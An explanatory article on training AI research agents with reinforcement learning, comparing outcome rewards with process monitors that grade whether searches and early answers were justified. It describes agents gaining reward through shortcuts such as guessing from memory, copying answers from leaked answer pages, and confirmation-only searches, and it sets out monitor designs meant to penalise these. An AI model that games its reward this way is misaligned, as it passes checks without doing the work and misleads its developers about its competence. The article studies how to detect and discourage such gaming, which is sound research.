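# Process monitors that reward AI research agents for justified answers

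## How research agents are trained and where a monitor fits

An AI research agent is a language model that looks for information before it answers a question. It writes a search query, reads the results, works out what is still missing and searches again, until it stops and answers. OpenAI, Google, Perplexity and Moonshot AI all offer such agents, and many research groups publish open ones. Developers usually train them by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts many questions, and training makes whatever it did in the successful attempts more likely, where success nearly always means that the final answer was correct.

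But an agent can be right without having done the research. It may guess, recall the answer from its training data, or come across a page that gives the answer away. One proposed remedy is a process monitor, a second model that reads the record of a run and judges whether the search and the decision to stop and answer were justified. Developers then include its judgment in the reward. Researchers disagree over how much of the agent's conduct such a monitor should grade and whether training needs one at all.

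### One run, step by step

Most open research agents follow the ReAct pattern, in which a model alternates between reasoning in text and calling a tool. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is a simple version. The model first reasons about the question. If it lacks information, it writes a search query between two special markers. The surrounding software stops the model at the closing marker, sends the query to a search engine, pastes the returned passages into the text and lets the model continue. The loop ends when the model writes an answer between another pair of markers or reaches its action limit.

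Other agents have more tools. The agent in *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) can search Google for links and snippets. It can also send a page and a query to a smaller language model, which answers using only that page. It has ten turns to finish.

The full record of a run is its trajectory. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *HaPRL*, write one down for an agent that searches inside large images by zooming in on parts of them. With a search in place of a zoom, their notation becomes

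τ = (h₁, s₁, o₁, …, hₙ, sₙ, oₙ, hₙ₊₁, a)

where h is a stretch of reasoning, s a search, o the result that came back and a the final answer. An agent that answers at once, without searching, leaves only (h₁, a). The model writes every h, every s and the a, while the o's come from outside. An answer is justified, in the sense that matters here, if the evidence the agent had gathered in o₁ to oₙ was enough to support a.

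### Rewarding the final answer

The model being trained is the policy, a rule that determines what to write next from the record so far. An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct. Wan and colleagues assign zero reward to every step of a run except the last, where the reward depends on the quality of the agent's answer.

The reward depends on what counts as correct. Jin and colleagues used exact match, which gives 1 if the answer string equals the reference answer and 0 if not, so a correct answer in different words scores 0. Many later agents were trained on word overlap with the reference, which can reward a false answer that shares most of its words with a true one. Wan and colleagues replaced word overlap with the verdict of a cheap language model and got a much better agent. Such a model is an answer judge, not a process monitor, because it compares the agent's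 answer with the reference and doesn't check how the agent reached it.

The reward then has to change the policy. A common method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which came out of DeepSeek's work on mathematical reasoning in 2024. The policy attempts the same question G times, each run i receives a reward Rᵢ, and the method compares each run with its siblings:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of R₁ … R_G) / (standard deviation of R₁ … R_G)

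Aᵢ is the run's advantage. Training makes the run's text more likely if Aᵢ is positive and less likely if it is negative, in proportion to its size. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that every token (a word or part of a word) in the run gets the same advantage. Training therefore makes a good query and a careless one in the same run either both more likely or both less likely.

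Search results need separate treatment because the policy did not write them. Jin and colleagues leave them out of the update. When they included the results, the average score of their 7-billion-parameter model fell from 0.431 to 0.343.

Jin and colleagues mostly used PPO rather than GRPO. PPO is an older method that trains an additional network to predict the reward. In their experiments, GRPO learned faster but eventually collapsed. Wan and colleagues preferred RLOO, which compares each run's reward with the average reward of the other runs in its group. The choice among these methods does not change what earns the reward.

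### Five runs on one question

Suppose an agent attempts one question five times. (Real groups are often larger; Chen and colleagues sample eight runs.)

| Run | What the agent did | Answer | Outcome reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Searched fully and found the evidence | Correct | 1 | +0.5 |
| B | Searched once; the result held all the evidence needed | Correct | 1 | +0.5 |
| C | Guessed from memory | Correct | 1 | +0.5 |
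| D | Copied the answer from a leaked answer page | Correct | 1 | +0.5 |
| E | Searched carefully | Wrong | 0 | −2 |

The mean reward is 4/5, or 0.8. The squared distances from it are 0.04 for each of the four correct runs and 0.64 for E. They average 0.16, so the standard deviation is 0.4. A correct run gets (1 − 0.8)/0.4 = +0.5, and E gets (0 − 0.8)/0.4 = −2. (This follows Chen and colleagues in dividing by the number of runs. Software that divides by one less gives about +0.45 and −1.79, with the same pattern.)

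Training therefore reinforces the guess in C and the copying in D as strongly as the research in A. In *Chaining the Evidence*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) similarly object that outcome rewards for search agents reinforce right answers reached by following only a few of the clues in a question, or by making up something that happens to be correct.

Training treats E worst, discouraging every one of its queries four times as strongly as it reinforces A, even though E's queries may have been the best of all. *HindSearch* (2026) objects that a single score of zero discards all information about how the run failed, although the queries, results and reference answer together often show what the agent should have searched for.

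A lucky guess is reinforced most on difficult questions, where searching usually fails. If C is the only correct run of the five, the mean is now 0.2, the standard deviation is still 0.4, and C's advantage is +2 while the other four get −0.5. Some researchers have proposed, for other reasons, not dividing by the standard deviation. The objection in the textbook is that this would weaken the signal from questions with only a few correct runs, which may be valuable. Its value depends on how those runs reached the correct answer, which an outcome reward doesn't measure.

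If E also finds the right answer, all five rewards are 1, the mean is 1, and every numerator is zero. The policy then learns nothing from the group, neither to prefer A nor to avoid D. The same happens when every run is wrong. *ARBOR* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that groups with uniform outcomes are far from rare when training search agents, and that adding a process score produced differing rewards in up to 42% of them. A process signal could therefore stop training from rewarding C and D, and could also give the policy something to learn from when every run in a group has the same outcome.

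### From mathematics to search

The idea of supervising the process developed in research on mathematics. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained a language model on grade-school word problems and counted both wrong final answers and correct answers reached through a faulty step. A model trained on final answers alone got 23.5% of the problems wrong, and human annotators found a faulty step behind 19.8% of its correct answers. A model trained to imitate human worked solutions got 22.3% wrong, but only 11.4% of its correct answers had a faulty step. The figures for faulty steps are rough because annotators often disagreed, but they suggest that two training methods can produce similar error rates on final answers and considerably different rates of faulty reasoning.

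The best system in that study cut faulty reasoning to 3.4% by using a reward model, a separate network that scores candidate solutions and selects which ones to train on. Although this reward model was trained only on final-answer labels, its scores agreed better with human judgments of the steps than with those labels. Uesato and colleagues warn that this result may be specific to their dataset.

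At OpenAI, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2024) took up the question on harder problems in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They collected 800,000 human labels on individual steps and trained a reward model on them. When choosing among 1,860 solutions to each problem, this model picked a correct one 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a reward model trained on final answers. The team deliberately did not train the model that wrote the solutions against the reward model, so these results concern only grading. In its announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), OpenAI described the method as rewarding each correct step of reasoning and said it was unknown how far the results would apply beyond mathematics.

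A search step is harder to judge than a step in a proof, which is either right or wrong, as a competent reader can usually tell. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *SRR-Judge* that there is no single correct search on the live web, and that a small change in a query can bring back quite different pages. The value of a search also depends on what the agent has already read, so a query that is sensible at the second step may be wasteful at the sixth.

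The first widely copied recipes for search agents did not reward the search process. *Search-R1*, published in March 2025, used exact match as its entire reward, with no reward model and no credit for correct formatting. It trained small Qwen models on two question-answering datasets, with Wikipedia as the source to search. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 0.431 over seven benchmarks, against 0.304 for a standard system that retrieves passages once and then answers. The model also learned to search more often during training, although the reward did not count searches. *ReSearch* (2025), from the same month, took a similar approach, using GRPO and no labelled reasoning steps.

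That is a success for outcome reward, and anyone arguing for a monitor has to account for it. But the benchmarks also score answers by exact match, so they don't measure how many of the correct answers were based on evidence.

### What a monitor can see and where its verdict goes

The designer of a monitor has to decide what to show it. The simplest option is to show it only the run. The judge that Zhang, Dong and colleagues trained sees only the steps up to the one it is rating, which is the same information the agent had. Liu and colleagues show their judge two runs on the same question and a written criterion, and ask which run did better on that criterion.

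Other designs give the monitor information that the agent lacks. In HindSearch, the judge reads the whole of a failed run alongside the reference answer. The critic in *CriticSearch* (2025) does the same, and without the answer its step-by-step rewards were moderately less accurate, measured against human annotations. Chen and colleagues show the monitor how a person searched the same image, which they recorded from mouse movements on 1,104 questions. With any of these designs, the designer has to make sure that the verdict still concerns what the agent could reasonably have done with the evidence it had.

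The other decision is where in training to use the monitor's verdict. Suppose a monitor makes no mistakes and gives 1 to A, B and E and 0 to C and D.

**The process score can be added to the reward.** At half weight, A and B earn 1.5, C and D earn 1, and E earns 0.5. The careful failure gets some credit, but the guess still earns more. *Search When Needed, Proceed When Reliable* (2026) adds a process score in this way, whether or not the final answer is correct.

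The monitor's score can be **multiplied with the reward**, so that A and B keep their 1 and the other three get 0. Chen and colleagues multiply by a graded score, which also ranks correct runs against each other. Their rule, called an answer gate, gives process credit only when the answer is correct. This removes any incentive to search well but answer wrongly, but it also treats E like C and D. Zhang, Lv and colleagues use a softer mixture in which a correct answer alone earns 0.7 and well-cited evidence can earn the remaining 0.3.

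The monitor's verdict can also be **subtracted as a penalty**. With a yes-or-no verdict and a penalty of 1 for rejected runs, the rewards are the same as under multiplication, but the monitor only has to look for a list of faults. *Long-MDR* (2026) lowers the answer judge's score for faults such as repeated searches, but never below zero. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) distinguish a penalty that grows with the monitor's suspicion from a fixed one that applies above a threshold.

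Wong and colleagues also tried using the monitor to discard runs, dropping the flagged ones from training. In the example, this removes C and D, so the policy learns only from A, B and E. Training then no longer reinforces the guess, but it doesn't discourage it either. Zhang, Dong and colleagues select individual steps as well as whole runs. Their judge rates several candidates for each step, and the agent continues from the best one. They then train further on the finished runs with correct answers.

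There are three views on how to use these options. The first is that a monitor should grade the whole search, so that runs with the same answer earn different rewards depending on the research behind them. The second is that correctness should remain the main reward and the monitor should only penalise known shortcuts, much as *The Verification Horizon* (2026) uses one to correct the reward of coding agents. The third is that training should do without a judge and derive its signal from the run itself, for example by measuring how much more answerable the question becomes after each search, as *OASES* (2026) does.

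## When an early answer is justified and when it is a shortcut

Whichever view is right, training needs a way to distinguish run B, where one search found everything the agent needed, from run C, where the agent guessed. Both answers are correct, and counting searches barely separates the runs, because the agent in C could add a pointless query to make its run look like B.

Suppose the question asks for the birthplace of the architect who designed the Sydney Opera House. In run B, the agent searches for this and finds a biography saying that Jørn Utzon designed the building and was born in Copenhagen. In run C, the agent remembers that the architect was a Dane called Utzon and answers with Denmark's capital, which happens to be right. But Utzon grew up in Aalborg, and an agent that vaguely remembered this could have answered "Aalborg" just as confidently.

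### Four shortcuts and three legitimate short runs

Run C is the clearest case of answering from memory. An agent is harder to catch if it has already settled on Copenhagen, searches for "Utzon Copenhagen" and stops at the first page containing both words. The record then includes a search and a page that seems to support the answer, although the agent searched only for confirmation.

An answer is premature when the agent stops before its evidence supports a conclusion. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) describes an extreme case in which Qwen3-8B, a small open model, was given an information source that failed three times before it started working. Once the researchers told the model it could answer without evidence, it answered 55% of the questions before receiving any real result.

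When a question has several conditions, an agent can also take a shortcut by answering before it has checked them all. An agent looking for a film that matches a given director, year and prize may find one that fits the first two and never check the prize. In *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate*, Soudani, Lingg and colleagues (2026) measure how much of a question the evidence covers by scoring each condition 1 if the evidence covers it fully, 0.5 if partly and 0 if not at all. The agent in the film example would score 1, 1 and 0, an average of 0.67, whether or not it had found the right film.

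The last shortcut is run D's leaked answer. Like B, D consists of one search and one page. But B's page is a biography of Utzon, with facts from which anyone can work out the answer, while D's is an answer sheet that gives only the answer to a test question.

Run B is legitimate because a single page held all the evidence. One query can also settle several parts of a question if it returns several useful documents. And an agent may start from a hypothesis, even one from memory, as long as it tests it. *Explore Before Committing* (2026) builds a search method on this idea. The agent writes down several plausible hypotheses, gathers evidence on each within a fixed budget, compares the evidence across them, and either answers or revises the hypotheses for another round.

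The length of a run is a poor guide to whether an early answer is justified or a shortcut. *KARL* (2026), which trains search agents by reinforcement learning, describes one attempt in which the agent answered after 57 steps and another in which it answered after 7. On a question that required arithmetic with sports statistics, the same agent gave up after 13 queries without answering, which the researchers count as a reasoning failure rather than efficiency.

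### How much agents rely on memory

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026), published in May by researchers at the Harbin Institute of Technology and the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu, provides the most direct evidence on memory. The researchers tested six models without tools on four benchmarks, allowing four attempts at each question. On BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions meant to require sustained browsing, MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% correctly in at least one attempt. Across all six models and four benchmarks, these closed-book scores ranged from 20.4% to 62.0% and averaged 38.9%.

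That is a lot for questions that supposedly need a search, but it overstates what the models reliably know, because a question counted as solved if any of the four attempts was right. A model that answers correctly with probability p on each try succeeds at least once in four with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁴, which reaches 44.5% when p is only about 14%. MiniMax's average success rate on a single attempt could therefore lie anywhere between 14% and 44.5%. The prompt also told the models to commit to a candidate that fitted most of the clues and to make an educated guess when uncertain, so the correct answers include lucky guesses, like the one in run C, as well as knowledge.

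The researchers then studied how agents search when they have tools, using BrowseComp-Plus, a version of the benchmark with a fixed document collection and labels marking the documents that support each answer. For each query, they traced where its key information had first appeared. In every model, more than half of the queries drew that information from the model's own reasoning rather than from anything it had retrieved, and the share rose above 60% later in the runs. When a search returned a supporting document, the agents used it less than a third of the time, with rates from 24.7% for GLM-5.1 to 32.2% for DeepSeek v3.2.

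The paper calls this pattern intrinsic knowledge dependence. The figure on queries is weaker evidence for it than it looks, because a good human researcher also searches for things that no document has suggested yet. The low use of evidence is more worrying, but the researchers counted a document as used only if it appeared in the agent's reasoning or answer within the next three rounds. They would have missed any later use.

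So that memory would not help, the team wrote 335 new questions. Each depends on at least one fact published in the previous 90 days, drawn from news records and databases of films, games, sports results, software vulnerabilities and earthquakes. They excluded famous events and dropped any question that one of three human testers could solve within half an hour.

Without tools, every model scored below 2% on the new questions. With search, eleven models averaged between 28.0% and 43.2%, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. The new questions don't seem harder to research, since human searchers solved 31% of them and 30% of the BrowseComp questions. The models' ranking also changed. DeepSeek v3.2 came last on BrowseComp with 51.4% but scored 37.6% on the new questions, ahead of GLM 5.1, which fell from 68.0% to 33.9%.

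The most useful finding for a monitor may be about run length. Agents finished a large cluster of BrowseComp questions within very few turns, but that cluster mostly disappeared on the new questions. Many of the short BrowseComp runs were therefore probably quick checks of a remembered answer, so there is some reason to be suspicious of short runs on old, well-known material.

### Testing a hypothesis or only confirming it

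If agents generate most of their queries from their own ideas, it matters a lot what happens when an idea is wrong. Xiao and Yu (2026) tested this with ten models in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*. They used fictional worlds, each with 19 to 29 short documents about invented people and relationships, so that the models could not recall the facts from training. The agent received the same question with and without a wrong hypothesis from the user, and had eight tool calls to find the answer.

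The wrong hypothesis lowered the accuracy of GPT-5.6 Luna by 43.5 percentage points and that of GPT-5.6 Sol by 42.0, but it made almost no difference to three of the Claude models. The share of runs in which a search returned any evidence against the hypothesis fell by 55.5 points for Luna and 41.0 for Sol. GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5 found such evidence about as often as before, yet each still lost 21 points of accuracy.

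It would be natural to have a monitor check whether the agent looked for contrary evidence, and that would catch the failure in the GPT models. It would miss an agent that opens the contrary document and keeps its answer anyway. Xiao and Yu also tried instructing agents to seek counter-evidence or read both sides, and found that agents could open more of it and become less accurate. So the monitor also has to follow what the agent did with what it read. (In these experiments the hypothesis came from a user, and some of the effect may be deference. An agent may drop its own hunches more easily.)

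### When more searching makes the answer worse

Another experiment in *LiveBrowseComp* complicates the evidence so far, which suggests that a monitor should prompt agents to do more research. *LiveBrowseComp* deleted every document that supported the right answer from the BrowseComp-Plus collection, leaving irrelevant documents and others that looked relevant but did not help. The search tool still worked, but six models that had averaged 26.1% without any tools now averaged 6.2%. MiniMax M2.5, the best of them without tools, scored only 8.0%, and Kimi-K2.6 dropped to 2.3%, less than a tenth of its score without tools.

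When the models searched, they scored about three quarters lower than they could from memory. The researchers conclude that fruitless searching led agents to abandon correct first answers, and that a sound agent would have kept a plausible answer when it found no support.

The prompts and the scoring may explain part of the drop. The closed-book prompt told models to guess, while the prompt for most of the search agents told them to cross-check sources and avoid unsupported speculation. The scoring also treats declining to answer the same as giving a wrong answer. An agent that looked hard, found nothing and declined to repeat its hunch would therefore have lowered the score, even though many people would say it had behaved well.

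Evidence without this problem comes from studies that interrupt an agent and ask what it would answer now. Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald (2026), in *Predicting Partial Answer Quality and Utility in Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, did this after every search. They inserted the marker that opens an answer, recorded what the model wrote, and let the original run continue undisturbed. If Pᵢ is the quality of the answer after search i, measured by word overlap with the reference, then the usefulness of that search is

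Uᵢ = Pᵢ − Pᵢ₋₁

where P₀ is the quality of the answer before any search. An agent whose answers score 0, 1, 1 and 0 has made one useful search, one that changed nothing, and one that lost the right answer.

They applied this to two agents trained on outcome rewards, Search-R1 and R1-Searcher, on about 22,000 questions that each require several facts. Most searches had a usefulness of zero. In a typical run, only one search mattered, often an early one. The answer stopped improving after that search, but the agent kept searching. Some searches made the answer worse, and runs that lost quality early usually did not recover.

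By their figures, Search-R1 finished with a score of 0.549 on HotpotQA, a set of two-step questions. Searching added 0.265 of that, so the model would have scored 0.284, about half its final score, by answering from memory before its first search.

These agents waste only a few searches. Tian and colleagues trained a predictor of answer quality and used it to stop runs early, which removed about 11% of the searches and kept about 98% of the final quality. The average run made only two or three searches, so this saves roughly one search in every three or four runs.

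Agents can waste more steps on longer tasks. Soudani and colleagues interrupted seven agents in a similar way on BrowseComp-Plus, and let them reply that they had no candidate yet. Four came close to their final accuracy after several searches and gained little from the rest. In one run, the answer was available at the 8th iteration, but the agent didn't stop until the 23rd. GLM-4.7 and Tongyi's research agent, however, kept improving throughout, so a rule that stops one agent at the right moment would stop another too early. The team built a controller that signals when an agent should continue, change direction or stop. It reduced search calls by 14 on average and raised accuracy by 3%.

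Agents also abandon correct answers in ordinary runs. *KnowGPO* (2026) gives an example in which an agent trained with GRPO reached the correct answer, searched for four more turns and replaced it with a wrong one.

A monitor that penalises every early answer would push agents towards runs like that. However, the probing results measure whether the answer is correct, and a search can be worth making even if the answer stays the same. If the agent in run C had gone on to look up Utzon's biography, its answer would have been "Copenhagen" before and after, so Uᵢ would be zero, even though the search would have turned a guess into a supported answer.

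### Questions that need less research than planned

Some early answers look suspicious only because someone expected the question to be harder. *SAGE* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in training questions generated automatically at Google. One copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote questions meant to require three to seven searches of Wikipedia. A second copy tried each question four times, and the researchers measured difficulty by the fewest searches used in a correct attempt.

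On the first try, 71% of the questions were sound, meaning the second copy reached the intended answer at least once. Only 18% were both sound and as hard as intended, so about three quarters of the sound questions needed fewer searches than planned.

Gemini then compared the planned route with the actual one for questions that turned out too easy, and sorted them by cause.

| Why the question needed less search | Share of the easy questions |
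|---|---|
| The required facts were in the same document | 35% |
| The question was too specific | 31% |
| One query brought back several documents that should have needed separate searches | 21% |
| The question only looked complex | 13% |

The same-document and single-query cases together make up 56%, and they are the legitimate short runs described above. An over-specific question presumably contains details that lead a search engine straight to the right page, so a short run in that case isn't the agent's fault either.

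These shares may be inaccurate, partly because the same model wrote the questions, answered them and diagnosed the mismatches. The four categories describe the questions, so none covers an agent that answered from memory, although its instructions forbade that. And because Xu and colleagues took the shortest correct attempt out of four, one lucky guess could make a hard question look easy. The breakdown shows that short runs often have innocent causes, but not how often they do in ordinary training, where nobody selects the shortest correct attempt.

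The question-writer's plan is therefore a bad standard for a monitor. A monitor that required one search per step of the plan would reject run B, and it would often be wrong on questions like these.

### Three meanings of "justified"

The disagreements so far come partly from at least three different ideas of what justifies an answer, which lead to different verdicts on the same runs.

| An answer is justified if… | Run B | Run C | Run D |
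|---|---|---|---|
| the retrieved text supports it | Yes | No | Yes, taken literally |
| it is likely to be right, given everything the agent knows | Yes | Only if the agent's memory is reliable | Probably |
| a careful person would accept the route to it | Usually | No | No |

*Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (Shao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) labels the retrieved evidence at each step for clarity and sufficiency. An ideal agent answers if and only if the evidence is both clear and sufficient. Agents trained by reinforcement learning were right 31.6% of the time when they answered with good evidence and 8.4% of the time when they answered without supporting evidence.

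Rewarding final answers seems to have made agents more patient, even though they were not directly rewarded for patience, and this is a fair point in favor of outcome rewards. The untrained model answered without ever having reached good evidence in 63.1% of its runs, compared with 35.3% for the trained agents. The trained agents also became somewhat more likely to hold back when the evidence was already good, at 8.5% compared with 3.0%.

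However, the 8.4% understates how well memory performs. Shao and colleagues wanted to study retrieval, so before the test they removed questions that agents could answer without searching.

That exclusion shows a drawback of relying on retrieved text alone. If a model can reliably recall Utzon's birthplace, making it look the fact up takes extra time, and the experiment with deleted documents suggests that it may also reduce accuracy. A standard based on how likely the answer is to be right would let the model skip the lookup. Under that standard, run C is acceptable if the agent clearly recalled that Utzon came from Copenhagen, but not if it guessed Copenhagen because it is the biggest city in Denmark. Both cases can produce the same record, so a monitor can't tell them apart by reading the run. A developer could estimate how likely the answer was to be right by asking the model the same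 question many times without tools and checking how often it answers correctly.

Some researchers avoid the problem by asking only whether the agent could already produce the correct answer. *When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?* (2026) counts an early stop as safe if a fixed model can recover the official answer from the text retrieved so far, but states that this doesn't mean the evidence is complete. *AutoSearch* (2026) bases a reward on a similar test, which is an example of the third view. Correctness in hindsight is easy to measure, but it doesn't show whether the agent had a good reason or a lucky one. If Utzon had come from Aalborg, the agent in run C would have reasoned the same way and been wrong.

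Of the three standards, only what a careful person would accept clearly rules out the leaked answer in run D. It is also the vaguest, since some people would be satisfied with one biography in run B and others would want a second source. If "careful" comes to mean following the expected steps, applying it repeats the mistake of treating the question-writer's plan as the only route.

Support in the retrieved text is the best starting point for a monitor because it is the only standard the monitor can check against the record. The evidence must also cover every condition in the question and consist of facts about the subject, not a copy of the expected answer. With these two requirements added, B passes and C and D fail. The drawback is that an agent with an excellent memory sometimes has to run a search it didn't need. That seems acceptable in a research task, where the user usually wants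 something to check, but less so in a quick factual exchange.

The agent that remembers Copenhagen and then searches for confirmation remains a difficult case. If it finds a biography that gives Copenhagen as Utzon's birthplace, the answer is justified, wherever the idea came from. If it stops at a page that mentions only that Utzon studied in Copenhagen, the answer is still correct and the page contains both words it searched for, but the agent has found no evidence of where he was born.

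## The first view: a monitor should grade the whole search

Researchers who hold the first view want training to favor correct runs that did the research over those that didn't. They therefore need a grade that rises with the quality of the search and the evidence.

Zhang, Lv and colleagues use a question from their training data to show what an outcome reward misses. The question asks who took over a scenic riverside road in the early 1970s. Its clues start with a charity that raises money for three health organisations and lead to the road through a former capital city known for its stone buildings, the city's bus station and a highway. An agent trained on outcome rewards recognised the road from the last few clues, looked it up and gave the right answer, the St. Lawrence Parks Commission. It never identified the city, which was Kingston, Ontario. Just before answering, it considered Ottawa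 and St. Paul, then decided that the transfer of the road was the core of the question. An agent trained with a process grade identified Kingston and cited sources for every clue, though it took 41 rounds, compared with the first agent's 21.

The extra 20 rounds didn't change the answer, and some users would have preferred the faster agent. But the same habit could fail on harder questions. On a BrowseComp question about a spy who helped a journalist research a novel, the outcome-trained agent settled on an American columnist without finding the spy, and answered "American". The other agent identified the spy and the journalist, who was Australian.

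These are hand-picked cases. *Beyond Correctness* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides a broader measurement by comparing two published versions of Search-R1, one trained on correct answers alone and one with an additional reward for correct formatting. On HotpotQA, the two versions got 43.3% and 43.6% of the questions right. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judged whether the agent's reasoning after each search made proper use of the results. The plain version passed 56% of the time. The version with the formatting reward passed only 24% of the time, often because it went straight on to another query without discussing what it had found. An agent can use a document without writing about it, so these figures may understate how much the agents relied on evidence, but the two agents still left very different records despite their similar accuracy.

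### The five runs with grades

Suppose a monitor correctly grades the five runs on the Utzon question from 0 to 1, and an answer gate multiplies each grade by the outcome. Run B gets the same grade as run A because its one page held all the evidence.

| Run | Grade | Advantage from outcome alone | Reward with the gate | Advantage with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, full search | 0.9 | +0.5 | 0.9 | +1.19 |
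| B, one sufficient search | 0.9 | +0.5 | 0.9 | +1.19 |
| C, guess | 0.3 | +0.5 | 0.3 | −0.36 |
| D, leaked answer | 0.1 | +0.5 | 0.1 | −0.88 |
| E, careful but wrong | 0.9 | −2 | 0 | −1.13 |

The mean reward is now 0.44 and the standard deviation about 0.39. Training discourages the guess and the copying even though both gave the right answer, and it reinforces A and B more than twice as strongly as before. E still does worst, but its penalty is smaller.

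The policy can also learn from the grades when E finds the right answer too. In that case, A, B and E get +0.80, C gets −0.92 and D gets −1.49.

On hard questions the gate can fail completely. If the guess in C is the only correct answer, the rewards are 0.3 and four zeros. The mean is 0.06 and the standard deviation is 0.12, so C's advantage is (0.3 − 0.06)/0.12 = +2. It would be the same without a monitor, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the low grade. Only a grade of exactly 0 would remove the advantage, and then the policy would learn nothing from the group. A grade that averages several scores will rarely be exactly 0.

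### Checking every fact behind the answer

CaRR (citation-aware rubric rewards), from Zhang and colleagues, is the design that comes closest to the standard of evidence set out above. A rubric is a list of grading criteria. Before training, a language model splits each question into single-fact statements, with placeholders for whatever the agent has to find. The Utzon question would become "E1 designed the Sydney Opera House" and "E1 was born in E0", where E0 is the answer.

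After each run, a judge model, DeepSeek-V3.2, reads the agent's final response and records which name, if any, it gives to each placeholder. A statement with an unnamed placeholder fails. For the remaining statements, the software collects the text the agent had read from the pages it cites, and the judge decides whether this text fully supports each statement. Only the first 20 citations count, so the agent can't earn credit by citing everything.

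The software then checks that the evidence connects to the answer. It finds every supported statement that mentions the answer, then every supported statement that mentions another name from those statements, and so on. It drops any statement it cannot reach this way. Without this check, an agent could earn marks for true facts about people unrelated to its answer.

The grade r is the share of all statements that pass. In run B, a cited biography of Utzon would support both statements. A guess without citations and a leaked answer sheet containing only "Copenhagen" would both score 0, but a leaked page that also set out the facts could pass.

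The reward is

R = O × (0.7 + 0.3 × r / r_max)

where O is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and r_max is the highest grade in the group. With the grades from the table, the five runs would earn 1, 1, 0.8, 0.73 and 0, and their advantages would be +0.79, +0.79, +0.25, +0.07 and −1.91. CaRR prefers A and B to the guess and the copied answer, but as long as the group also contains a wrong run, it may still reinforce all four.

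Giving the grade more weight would correct that but reduce accuracy. Zhang and colleagues tried several weights on their smaller model, which averaged 28.7% over four benchmarks with no grade, 30.8% with a weight of 0.1, 36.6% with 0.3 and 32.4% with 0.5. They suspect that too much weight on the grade distracts the agent from finding the right answer.

CaRR was tested on two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 30 billion parameters, trained on 2,234 synthetic questions with eight runs sampled per question. The comparison agents had the same starting point and data but only an outcome reward. With the 64,000-token limit used in training, CaRR scored 5.1 points higher on the small model and 2.6 points higher on the large one. With twice that limit, the gains grew to 8.0 and 6.0 points.

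With the larger budget, both outcome-trained models scored slightly lower than they had before reinforcement learning. The small model fell from 30.3% to 28.7%, and the large one from 37.6% to 37.0%. This is probably because the outcome-trained agents made fewer tool calls as training went on, apart from a brief rise, and so learned little that would help them use a larger budget. The agents trained with CaRR also made fewer tool calls at first, but then searched more and more.

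The agents' evidence improved less than their accuracy. Zhang and colleagues took BrowseComp questions that all three versions of the large model had solved, each containing about ten statements. On average, the model supported and connected 4.5 of these statements before reinforcement learning, 4.0 after outcome training and 5.2 after training with CaRR. Even the best version left about half of the statements undocumented, by the same measure that CaRR trains on.

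The connection check mattered most. Without it, the small model's average fell from 36.6% to 31.9%, because the agent learned to satisfy isolated statements. Dropping the requirement to name every placeholder lowered the average by about two points.

CaRR needs questions that spell out all their conditions, as synthetic ones do. It also grades what the agent writes at the end, so an agent that read the right pages but cited them badly loses marks. And it requires every clue, even when a few settle the answer. In the Kingston question, half the clues were enough to find the road, but an agent trained this way will spend another 20 rounds on the rest.

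### Criteria learned by comparing runs

CaRR's criteria differ for every question but stay the same throughout training. Liu and colleagues wanted criteria that apply across questions and change as the agent improves. Their system, ARBOR, collects these criteria during training.

When the answers in a group differ in quality, an external model, Qwen-Plus, compares the run that produced the best answer with the worst run and with the runner-up. It drafts criteria describing what the best run did better in its search. Its instructions forbid criteria about whether the facts in the answer are correct. The software tests each draft criterion on the group it came from, and keeps it only if the runs score differently on it and the scores don't tend to be higher for worse answers.

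Once eight drafts accumulate, the external model merges recurring ideas into general criteria. The store holds at most six criteria. A criterion leaves the store if it fails to separate the runs more than five times in a row, or if high scores on it start to coincide with wrong answers.

The most common criterion, used to score 101 groups, is whether the agent established exactly which person or thing it was looking for before searching for facts about it. Another, used to score 84 groups, is whether the agent stopped once it had enough evidence.

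Two criteria are active at any time, and in each pairwise comparison a run gets 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. If s is a run's average score, its reward is

R = F + 0.1 × (s − mean s)

where F measures the answer's word overlap with the reference. Scores below the group's mean count only a quarter as much, so that training doesn't punish runs that were merely less good.

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on 2,000 questions with Google Search, alongside matched runs that received only F and a penalty for bad formatting.

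| Model | Accuracy with outcome reward | Accuracy with ARBOR | Gain | Gain according to an independent judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 55.6% | 59.6% | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| 8 billion | 56.9% | 61.1% | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| 14 billion | 60.8% | 62.8% | 2.0 | 1.9 |

The main accuracy figures come from Qwen-Plus, the model that also graded the training runs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a judge that was not used in training, gave closely matching results, so it is unlikely that the agents merely learned to write answers that Qwen-Plus scores highly. The gains were smaller when measured by exact match, between 1.5 and 2.0 points.

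The effect of the criteria depends heavily on where they come from. Liu and colleagues also tried criteria that a model wrote for each question using only the question and its reference answer. These raised the smallest model's score by 1.3 points, left the middle one's unchanged, and lowered the largest one's by 4.1 points. Criteria from comparing runs did better even when the system discarded them after one use, with gains of 3.0 and 1.6 points on the two smaller models and a loss of 0.7 on the largest. All three models improved only when the system stored these criteria and reused them.

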